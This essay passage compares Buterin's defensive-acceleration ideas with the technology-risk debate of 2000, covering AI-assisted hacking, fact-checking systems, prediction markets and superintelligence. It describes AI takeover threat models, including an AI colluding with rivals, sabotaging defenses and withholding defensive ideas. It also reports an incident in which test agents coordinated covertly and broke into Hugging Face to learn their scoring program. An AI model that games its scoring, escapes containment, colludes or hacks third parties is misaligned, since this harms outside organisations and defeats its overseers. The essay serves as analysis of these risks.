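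A company that installs patches after 30 days is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into an attack, and for almost the entire month if they need four hours. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install patches in about 10 days. Many organizations still take 30 to 60 days to patch critical flaws, according to Bloomberg Opinion, which cites a study that found companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

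The editors nevertheless thought defenders had at least a temporary advantage, partly because hackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws found in the first half of 2026. That percentage has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since one attacker used flaws in a single printing program to get into hundreds of organizations.

Some companies are trying to shorten the wait. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu version of Linux, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Those who do are protected sooner but run more risk of a failure like CrowdStrike's. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a free program that uses AI to write temporary shields that block a particular attack while the computer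 keeps running, giving its owner time to test the real patch.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the repair, but Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from little more than a rumor of it. If that is common, even discussing a repair with a few colleagues may reveal the flaw.

### Restricting the strongest tools to chosen defenders

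Buterin wants tools that work better for protection than for harm. A program that finds software flaws does not clearly qualify, because a thief can run the same search as the software's owner. AI companies have tried to make such programs defensive by choosing who may use them. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and then to members of its defensive security program, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. In October, Anthropic gave more security teams it had vetted access to Claude with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

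Limiting access to approved partners is a form of differential technology development because it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. When a Glasswing partner repairs an open-source program, everyone who updates it is safer, including people whom Anthropic would never have approved for access.

But a company decides who counts as a defender. OpenAI describes its plan as "democratizing access" to defensive tools, though only for "trusted actors". A large bank can easily show that it is trustworthy, but a volunteer who maintains an important program from a country under American sanctions may be unable to. A company could also cut off a researcher who had embarrassed it. Everyone else has to work with models whose safeguards sometimes block defensive work as if it were an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber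 tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security.

The restrictions may also fail to keep such abilities from attackers. In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, the founder of the security company Intruder calls the restrictions impractical. One of his researchers used generally available models to build an automated system that found a serious flaw in WordPress software and worked out how to exploit it. The founder has an interest in emphasizing the danger because he sells protection against such attacks. But the startup AISLE has similarly reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

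If ordinary models are only a few months behind, a temporary restriction is a reasonable compromise for d/acc. It gives defenders a head start when they need it most, and then anyone can use the tools. A permanent list of approved users would be much harder to reconcile with Buterin's principles, because it would make the security of the world's computers depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them.

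The need for defense can also become a reason to build more powerful models. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers it the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Pachocki added that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". In 2000, More had argued for much the same reason that open societies should develop the most advanced technology first. But every competitor can use both arguments, and each new model then gives its developer's rivals another reason to hurry.

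### Fact forums, hypertext and betting markets

Kurzweil did not discuss protecting people from falsehood and manipulation in his reply to Joy. Drexler had covered the subject in two chapters of *Engines of Creation* (1986), because he thought a society that misjudged technical questions might not survive the arrival of nanotechnology.

One of his proposals was the fact forum, which he adapted from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's idea of a science court. Each side in a dispute would list the factual claims it considered most important. With a referee's help, the two sides would question each other and look for statements both could accept. A panel of technical experts would then write an opinion on whatever was still in dispute. The forum would publish the agreed statements and the panel's opinion but make no policy recommendations. This might work for a question such as the safety of a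 reactor, where the experts can take weeks, but it is far too slow for a rumor that reaches a million people within hours.

Drexler's other proposal was a publishing system based on hypertext, text with links that a reader can follow. On today's web a critic can link to a misleading article, but the article's readers have no way of knowing that the criticism exists. He wanted links to work in both directions, so that a good rebuttal would be visible from the page it rebutted. In the late 1990s the Foresight Institute supported CritLink, a program that let people attach comments to any web page, but it never became popular. In 2023 Buterin made a similar suggestion, that browsers could display crowd-sourced corrections across the whole internet.

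Around 1990, Robin Hanson also proposed that people bet on disputed scientific questions, so that those who knew most would have a reason to share what they knew and those who were merely confident would lose money. He tried the idea at Xanadu, a company developing hypertext where Miller also worked, with bets on questions such as whether cold fusion was real.

Buterin knew of Hanson's work by 2014, when he published an introduction to futarchy, Hanson's proposal that a society should vote on its goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Prediction markets are therefore one of the few parts of d/acc that he demonstrably took from one of the futurists of 2000.

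### Corrections that opponents agree on

The social network X, formerly Twitter, runs Community Notes, the fact-checking system that Buterin praises most. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the corrections. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The program estimates this by fitting a simple model to all the ratings:

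predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* tends to be, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is how strongly note *n* appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and the program generally publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.4. The program infers the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on who is on the left or the right.

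Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A partisan note gets 900 helpful ratings from one side and 100 unhelpful ratings from the other. The model fits these ratings if

0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0

so *f*ₙ is 0.5 and *i*ₙ is only 0.2. A second note gets helpful ratings from 80 percent of each side. Its *f*ₙ is zero and its *i*ₙ is 0.5, so the program publishes it and rejects the first note, although 90 percent of raters liked the first one. The real program also pulls its estimates toward zero, which makes it harder for a note to succeed on a handful of ratings.

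Agreement between opponents seems to be a good, though imperfect, guide to the truth. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 published notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97 percent entirely accurate. The notes also reduce reposting. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 posts with estimates of how they would have spread without a note. People reposted a post about 46 percent less after a note appeared, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only a little over a tenth, because most of the reposting had happened before the note arrived.

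The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of the notes volunteers submitted to X's Community Notes never reached the public. Some deserved to fail, but others were accurate notes on subjects where the two sides could not agree, which is where readers may need help most. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suspected that it was too slow. In 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, which people still rate. This could get notes out faster if the raters can keep up.

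The system also depends on its raters being real people. Someone with thousands of fake accounts could have half of them imitate one side and half the other for a while, then have them all approve the same false note. Buterin's anonymous proofs of citizenship could help, since they would limit each person to one account without requiring a name.

### Turning bets into probabilities

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a share sells for 30 cents, a trader who believes the event has a 50 percent chance can expect an average profit of 20 cents by buying one. Buying pushes the price up, and traders who think the price is too high push it down by selling. People can therefore read the price as a rough estimate of the probability. In November 2023, a market on Sam Altman's future at OpenAI helped Buterin judge how much each new report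 in the crisis mattered.

He also noted that most markets attract too few traders to be useful. Hanson had worked out a solution for this. A sponsor sets up an automatic dealer that is always willing to trade, at the price

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares it has sold, and *b* is an amount the sponsor chooses. If *b* is 100, the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 80 percent can buy about 139 "yes" shares for $92, which raises the price to 80 cents. She expects to collect $111, so she has a reason to share what she knows even if nobody else is trading. The sponsor can never lose more than *b* × ln 2, or about $69. A health agency could pay for forecasts of an obscure disease in this way. Buterin suggested another remedy, which is to let AI programs trade in markets that people ignore.

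Prices are less reliable for unlikely events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a practically impossible event happens trades at 3 cents. A trader who bets against the event has to tie up 97 cents until the market closes, perhaps a year later, to earn 3 cents, and might do better with a savings account. The price may therefore stay at 3 cents even if nobody thinks the event is that likely. Markets can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to collect on a bet that it would happen.

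Recent studies of the busiest markets have found mixed results. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. They found that 93 percent of the markets on PredictIt favored the eventual outcome, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, the largest of the three exchanges. Prices for the same event often differed between exchanges, which should not happen if traders are using all the available information. The percentages are a crude measure because the exchanges offered different questions, and because markets that give events a 60 percent chance should be wrong 40 percent of the time.

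In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets at random in 817 markets to test whether outsiders can distort the prices. The effect on prices faded but was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, and so were those where people could check the price against another source. Someone who wanted to mislead the public would therefore do best in a small market on a question that few people follow. A defender who relies on such a market for early warning of an epidemic should check whether anyone has a reason to manipulate it.

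### Persuasion by AI

A chatbot can change a person's mind in a private conversation without being truthful. In a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

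But the same ability can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Like a program that finds software flaws, persuasive AI is hard to classify because it can help or harm people, depending on who uses it and for what.

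Buterin included persuasion among the ways an AI might take over the world, and he proposed information defense as the answer. His favorite examples, Community Notes and prediction markets, are poorly suited to this threat. Community Notes corrects posts that many people can see and rate, but a private conversation with an AI leaves no such post, and the AI can tell each person something different. A prediction market can show that a forecast is far-fetched, but it doesn't help a lonely person recognize that a friendly chatbot is trying to get his savings.

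Legal liability might apply to some of these cases. Buterin cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage information defense, though a court can act only after somebody has noticed the deception. Software on the listener's side would have to provide any warnings during the conversation. In Buterin's story about the pandemic of 2042, everyone has an open-source AI assistant that runs on their own device. Such an assistant could check a stranger's claims as they arrived, but its owner would have to trust it more than the stranger, and an assistant trusted that much would be well placed to manipulate its owner. Experts can inspect open code for hidden instructions, but nobody can yet read a large AI model's intentions from its code.

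## AI as a defensive tool and as an adversary

Kurzweil and Buterin both made an exception for superintelligence. They expected better technology to protect people in other fields, but neither trusted defenses to stop a hostile AI far more capable than its builders. Both proposed much the same solution, that people merge with the machines. In 2025 Buterin partly withdrew his exception, and a public argument followed about whether defenses would matter against a superintelligence at all.

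### Intelligent machines in the debate of 2000

Futurists already counted AI among the dangers in 2000. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had named thinking machines, along with self-replicators, as basic threats to life on Earth. Joy feared that a robot species would replace humanity, and found support in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out after placental mammals arrived from the north. He expected that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he thought governments could use the proceeds of robot labor to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

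In the passage that troubled Joy, Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He thought a tiny elite would control them and would no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else or look after them like domestic animals. Buterin has the same two fears about AI, that it will escape human control and that a few people will control it completely.

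The debate lacked a defense against AI that turned hostile. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil asked who could say that robots would remain "reliably friendly to mere humans", but he was restating Joy's list of dangers and did not return to the question. He went on to recommend safeguards that suit self-replicating technologies but work much less well against something that can think.

| Kurzweil's safeguard | Against a replicator | Against a superintelligence |
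|---|---|---|
| No machines that can replicate in nature | A nanomachine without this ability cannot spread | An AI can copy itself as software, using ordinary computers |
| Broadcast architecture | A nanomachine cannot guess the codes it needs | An AI might steal the codes or talk an operator into sending them |
| "Immune" responses | Defenders study one attacker and then recognize its copies | An AI can use a new method each time |
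| Police surveillance | The police may catch a person who is making a germ | The dangerous work may be legal and take place at a large company |

Kurzweil soon acknowledged the problem. The Kurzweil Library's page on *Living with the Genie*, a 2003 essay collection, quotes his warning that methods "devised to control nanotechnology won't work for strong AI", by which he meant AI at the human level or above. He went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". He reasoned that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one.

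This was a large concession, because the defense-first position depends on building protection in time, and Kurzweil had now given up that premise for the most powerful technology on the list. Yet he did not dwell on the consequences in the book. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) was puzzled that Kurzweil's section on dangers included scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none for AI.

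Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also disputed the reason Kurzweil gave. He argued that a more intelligent machine will get around its restraints only if it wants to, so he proposed designing machines that do not want to. Researchers now call this alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Hibbard wanted law-abiding AIs to help detect and eliminate any machines built with other values. He noted that Kurzweil recommended the same approach for germs and nanomachines, where he also thought defense was difficult but necessary.

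### "Because it will be us"

Kurzweil had a different reason for hope. He expected AI to emerge from many separate projects and to end up inside people's bodies and brains. He predicted, in a sentence Hibbard quotes, that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He thought an open market would spread good values better than a secret government program could, because each small step toward strong AI would need buyers.

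Hibbard asked which of us would merge with machines. He expected the rich and powerful to do so first, and thought that without regulation the gaps in intelligence between people might grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets. He added that "we" also build and control nuclear weapons, but nobody concludes from this that an open market should supply them. He also pointed out that Kurzweil had just joined Joy in asking for secrecy about the 1918 influenza genome, although in Hibbard's view AI would be far more dangerous than a virus.

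Moravec's prediction about robot industries is an even better reply to Kurzweil, because it starts from the same free market and ends with human extinction. A sale shows only that a product pleased its buyer. An employer who replaces a hundred workers with an AI may be very satisfied with it, and so may an army that buys an autonomous weapon. Both purchases would count as market acceptance, but neither would make the AI more likely to share the values of the people it displaces or attacks.

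Nineteen years later, Kurzweil still relied on markets and merging, though he said much more about the dangers. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) warned that an AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack could also launch an offensive. He compared it to a drone that can carry either medicine or a bomb to a hospital. He also admitted that people could not fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explained them, just as the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a much stronger program. He saw promise in research on getting AIs to report everything relevant they know, instead of what they think people want to hear. But he considered better government and social institutions the most important safeguard.

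In the same article, Kurzweil raised a difficulty for his own solution. He expects brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, to start adding machine intelligence to human decisions in the 2030s. The machine part will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part starts at a tenth of the size of the biological part and doubles every year, after ten years it will be about 100 times as large, and the biological part will do only about one percent of the thinking. Kurzweil asked where human decision-making would be by then. He took the question as a reason to stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that merging makes AI safe. If the machine part had bad goals, they would be inside the person's head and would have the most influence on the person's decisions.

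Joy had raised a related worry in 2000. He took his concerns to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who replied that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Joy thought it far more likely that such a life would not be human in any sense we understand. If he was right, people who outcompeted machines by merging with them could still lose the humanity they had wanted to protect.

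### Friendly AI and automated engineers

Drexler saw AI as both a threat and a means of defense. In *Engines of Creation* he expected automated engineering systems to design machines far faster than people could, and he wanted the developers in the lead to use them to design active shields. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with matter and machinery, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Under this distinction, a system could excel at engineering without understanding how to manipulate its owners.

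Drexler developed this idea in his 2019 report, arguing that superintelligence might arrive as a collection of services, each performing a limited task, rather than as a single agent with plans of its own. To check an important answer, people could put the same question to several systems that differed in training and knowledge and had no way to coordinate a lie. Drexler had worried about thinking machines since the 1980s, and his report makes him an early supporter of the kind of AI that Buterin now recommends.

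Yudkowsky doubted that people could restrain a superintelligence from the outside. In 2001 he set out a long plan for "Friendly AI", which would keep its benevolent goals even if it rewrote its own program. He rejected regulation and relinquishment, and favored selective support for projects that took the problem seriously. He was proposing differential technology development within AI research a year before Bostrom named the general idea.

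In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom described a superintelligence that destroys humanity because of a mistake in its goals. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

In 2008 Yudkowsky sketched how an AI confined to computers might gain physical power. It would design proteins that assemble themselves into useful structures and e-mail the genetic sequences to companies that make such molecules to order. It would then persuade or pay someone to mix the vials. The mixture would form a primitive nanomachine that could build better ones, all within about a week. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the biology may be much harder than he supposed. But the story changed the way many people thought about Joy's three dangers, which in 2000 were separate,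 each with its own possible defense. In Yudkowsky's account a hostile AI uses genetics and nanotechnology as tools, so a defender has to win in all three fields against the same enemy.

### Why Buterin treats AI differently

Buterin accepted much of this account in *My techno-optimism*. Unlike an ordinary technology, even a nuclear bomb, which does nothing until somebody uses it, a superintelligence could choose its own actions, and he thought it might become the dominant species on the planet. Many different goals would also lead it to acquire resources and protect itself. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more with more computers and none if somebody switched it off, so it might threaten people without hating them. Buterin thought nobody knew how to give an AI a goal of protecting humans that would still work in an unexpected situation.

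He also disagreed with the accelerationists who expect competition among many AIs alone to keep people safe. He doubted that people could be more than pets in a world dominated by superintelligent AIs, even kind ones.

His alternative, which he restated in *d/acc*, has three steps:

1. Developers build AI as a tool that people direct, not as a highly autonomous agent.
2. They link people and AI more closely, using virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical signals of muscles, and brain-computer interfaces.
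3. Superintelligence eventually arrives as a tightly coupled combination of people and machines.

Buterin illustrated the first step with drawing programs. Many image generators produce a finished picture from one written request. He would prefer a program in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that pilots wear or steer in Japanese comics. An AI that consults its user at every step has less need to plan far ahead on its own, and so has fewer opportunities to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

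This safety slows the work down, which is why he wants the second step. Suppose a job takes 1,000 decisions. An AI working alone needs one second for each and finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 20 seconds thinking about each decision and 10 seconds typing a response, the job takes more than eight and a half hours. A perfect brain-computer interface would remove the typing but would not speed up the person's thinking, so the job would still take almost six hours, 21 times as long as the AI alone.

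A company or army in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to remove the person from the process. Only the third step addresses this, because it moves some of the thinking into the machine. Biological improvements to the brain might also help, as Buterin suggested in 2023, and so might uploading minds to computers.

The third step is where d/acc most resembles any of the futurists of 2000. Like Kurzweil, Buterin thinks unaided people will be unable to compete with superintelligence and hopes they will become part of it instead. They agree more on this outcome than on the reasons for it. Kurzweil predicted that the market would guide the merger, while Buterin thinks it will happen only if developers deliberately favor it over autonomous agents. He also wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work on brain interfaces, since a company that can read and write people's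 thoughts would have more power than any ruler in history. His answer to Hibbard's question about who merges first is that the technology must be open to everyone, although open designs will not make brain surgery cheap.

So far, developers have not taken these steps in the order Buterin wants. AI companies already sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, while brain implants have reached only a small number of patients, most of them with paralysis. The third step is a coherent long-term hope, but it offers no protection from a superintelligence that arrives in the next few years.

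### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal at humanity's expense, and the combined system, Consensus-1, kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

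Buterin responded with an essay that July. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with detailed comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers also commented. Buterin expected AI to develop more slowly than in the scenario, but he accepted its pace for the sake of argument and disputed the ending. He examined the means an AI might use to take over, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and judged its success "far from a slam dunk".

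He mainly objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in the world's buildings by then. He also expected wearable devices that would make and inject medicines as soon as they detected an infection. He concluded that a biological attack would probably not wipe out humanity cleanly, though a war of this kind would still be extremely dangerous. To defend against persuasion, he wanted people to have AIs on their own devices that are "explicitly loyal to them".

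The case for catastrophe in the scenario comes down to three claims:

1. The first superintelligence has goals that its developers did not intend, and they trust it anyway.
2. Nobody independent of it has a trustworthy AI that is almost as capable.
3. As a result, nobody can build and run defenses that would stop it.

Buterin granted the first claim for the sake of argument and denied the second. His critics mostly defended the second. His case depends on someone other than the hostile AI or its allies making the filters, sensors and loyal assistants, and the critics denied that this would happen.

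Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any its opponents could think of, so blocking particular methods proves little. The objection has force, but it would apply equally to any defense. A chess master can be confident of beating a beginner without knowing which moves she will play, but she could not win if she started with only a king. The dispute is about how large a handicap d/acc could impose on a superintelligence.

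Demski's other objection is harder to answer. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so defensive inventions would come from the AIs that people need protection from. These AIs could fail to invent a defense or supply a poor one. Another commenter imagined an AI that designs a virus and then sells the world air filters that stop every virus except that one.

Kokotajlo thought the AIs could do this without arousing suspicion by conspicuously funding all sorts of d/acc projects and leaving out only those that would obstruct a takeover. He compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Most people do not want the company to gain unaccountable power, but when it neglects reforms that would prevent this, they cannot agree on whether the neglect is sinister.

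Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI takeovers, suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the developers could train it not to. But the test can't reveal ideas that the experts wouldn't think of themselves. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on defenses, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

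They also disagreed about how much time there would be. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little because both a takeover and broad physical defenses would take years to prepare. Let *L* be the time the hostile AI needs to prepare its attack, *D* the time defenders need to install their equipment, and *g* the number of months by which they start late. The defenders are ready in time if

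*g* + *D* < *L*

If the attacker needs 30 months and installation takes 18, a six-month delay leaves six months to spare. If the attacker needs only 12 months, the defenders are too late even if they start at the same time. In both examples, the speed of construction matters more than the six-month delay. However, sabotage could lengthen *D*, and Kokotajlo expected a more capable AI to find ways to do this. He also expected companies that align their AIs to fall more than three months behind those that do not, so a friendly AI would be unlikely to be close behind the leader.

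Defending buildings and networks would not be enough against an attacker with an army. Kokotajlo said that even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat the robots and drones that Consensus-1 had manufactured in the United States and China. Buterin had partly anticipated this, since one of his conditions for success was that local authorities, not one AI, should control physical security. He thought the world could still choose between buying everything from one company and using local, open-source systems. The researcher Lukas Finnveden doubted that AI-run police could match a national military. He thought a government might give different military units different AIs, but warned that the AIs might all be misaligned and conspire.

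Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would conspire with other AIs when it could make a deal with people and inform on the rest. Courts could enforce a contract with people, but AIs plotting a coup would have to rely on one another's promises. Finnveden favored offering such deals but thought people probably would not credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought the AI would break the deal once people were no longer useful, and that any tool it gave them to verify its honesty would have a hidden flaw.

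Yudkowsky, who said he had not read the essay, objected to the general expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead. Chatbots had reportedly drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk them out of these. He also noted that Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research or invest heavily in defense. The Covid example is better, because an AI had already reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The ability existed, but nobody had turned it into a widely used defense before it was needed, which is what worried him.

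Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than his own scenario, that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if one AI might dominate, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. He preferred international coordination on AI development, which he thought could work even if attack generally beats defense. Buterin had written that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and hunt wolves less. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armor for everyone is impractical. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to ensure that the most powerful AIs are always trustworthy.

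He also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, showing who builds the defenses and when, and how humanity survives until 2035. The request was fair, because a list of defenses can leave out who controls them.

The exchange suggests that Buterin's argument depends more on decentralization than on defense. Air filters and secure networks could make a takeover much harder if several independent groups have capable AIs and at least one of those AIs is trustworthy, but the same filters may be worthless if one untrustworthy AI already supplies everyone's technology. Davidson concluded that Buterin's view is a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI work into a single project. But more developers also mean more competition, and Kokotajlo thinks competition makes developers careless about alignment.

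### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

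The incident is a concrete example of one part of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's old argument. No one gave the agents a hostile goal, but many of them broke into another company's computers because it was a useful step toward a higher score, and the barriers around them failed. The incident is also evidence against relying on a developer to contain its own AI, since the victim made the attack public before the developer knew of its own role.

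It is much weaker evidence for the ending of *AI 2027*. The agents were far from superintelligent, and their interest in the scoring program does not suggest a plan to seize power. They also came from the same company, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether AIs from rival developers would conspire, as Finnveden fears. Some 500 agents did not join the attack, but Davidson's hope for informers would require AIs to warn a human.

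Hugging Face had no part in the test, and better security on its computers might have stopped the agents whatever mistakes OpenAI had made. That is a good argument for armoring the sheep. Kokotajlo could reply that these agents were weak enough for people to discover what they had done, and that a more capable group might have hidden it.

OpenAI nevertheless argues that defenders need aligned AI at least as capable as what attackers will have. The argument continues a long tradition, from Drexler's automated engineers to Hibbard's law-abiding AIs. It holds against human attackers, because people who defend software by hand will fall behind criminals who use AI. But it assumes that the defensive AI is aligned, and the events of July give reason to doubt that its developers can tell whether it is.

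How much this matters depends on what the AI does. People can verify an AI-written proof without trusting the AI. Engineers can test a patch before installing it and remove it if it causes trouble, though a clever AI might hide a weakness the tests miss. No comparable check exists for an AI that advises a government about which rival AI to trust, or for one that controls an army.

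## What each position would still forbid or slow

Kurzweil and Buterin both accepted some limits on building or running machines whose safety nobody can check. Kurzweil supported a permanent ban on one type of nanomachine, and Buterin wants the world to be able to shut down most of its AI computing for a year or two.

### Foresight's rules for replicators

Kurzweil took his ban from guidelines that the Foresight Institute began drafting before Joy published his essay. In February 1999 the institute and a partner organization held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, with Drexler, Merkle, Miller and Peterson among the participants. They were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed Joy's essay. The organizers then invited Joy to a session in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. They published the guidelines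 that June.

The central rule was that no artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several design rules supported it:

- A device should need an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it starves if it escapes.
- It should need instructions from outside in order to copy itself.
- It should stop working on a date that its makers set in advance.
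- If it carries its own plans, it should carry them in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles them.

The last rule was meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium copies its DNA with one letter wrong, the offspring usually survives and occasionally does so better than its parent. A machine with scrambled plans cannot build anything, so no improved version can appear by accident.

The drafters wanted anyone to be able to buy the products of nanotechnology, but they would have limited the tools for developing it, where possible, to people who had agreed to the guidelines. At first, developers would police themselves, insurers might give discounts to those who complied, and courts would punish misuse. Violators would ideally lose access to patents and markets. Laboratory certification, surprise inspections and legal penalties might follow later. The model was the American rules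 of the 1970s for research that combines DNA from different organisms, which private companies followed voluntarily.

The drafters did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. The same objection applies to their own rule, since one developer who breaks it could release a replicator. They could answer that a narrow rule gives people less reason to cheat, because a factory can make nearly everything it might want to sell without machines that can survive in the wild, but this does not apply to somebody who wants a weapon. Neil Jacobstein, who led the revision of the guidelines for years, conceded in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that stopping one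 might take monitoring and an "immune system". He saw the rule and such defenses as complementary.

The guidelines had little effect on the law. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, the company that employed Merkle and Freitas. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Zyvex's chief executive urged funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow them. According to Freitas and Merkle, Kurzweil and Peterson advised Congress on a nanotechnology bill in 2003, and the House of Representatives voted for a study of safety rules for self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law called only for a study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials and devices.

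By 2006 Jacobstein had turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He admitted that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines hard for people to accept. Freitas and Merkle wanted a legal ban on unsafe replicators, with national and international penalties. Nobody has yet built a machine that would test either approach.

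### The broadcast architecture step by step

Drexler's original assembler carried a complete set of plans and a computer to read them. In 1992 Merkle proposed taking out both. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, his design works roughly like this:

1. An ordinary computer, large enough for people to see and switch off, holds the plans for a product.
2. It works out every movement needed to build the product and breaks the work into very simple steps, such as moving an arm one nanometer to the left.
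3. It broadcasts each step to a great many microscopic constructors, for example as pulses of pressure in the liquid around them.
4. Each constructor carries out the step and waits for the next one.
5. If the broadcast stops, the constructors stop too.

Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders". A constructor can help build a copy of itself if the computer sends the right steps, but the copy also depends on the computer for instructions. Freitas and Merkle point out that, besides being safer, constructors without plans can be smaller and simpler, and an operator can quickly switch them to a new product. They compare the arrangement to a living cell, where the nucleus sends out chemical messages that as many as ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins.

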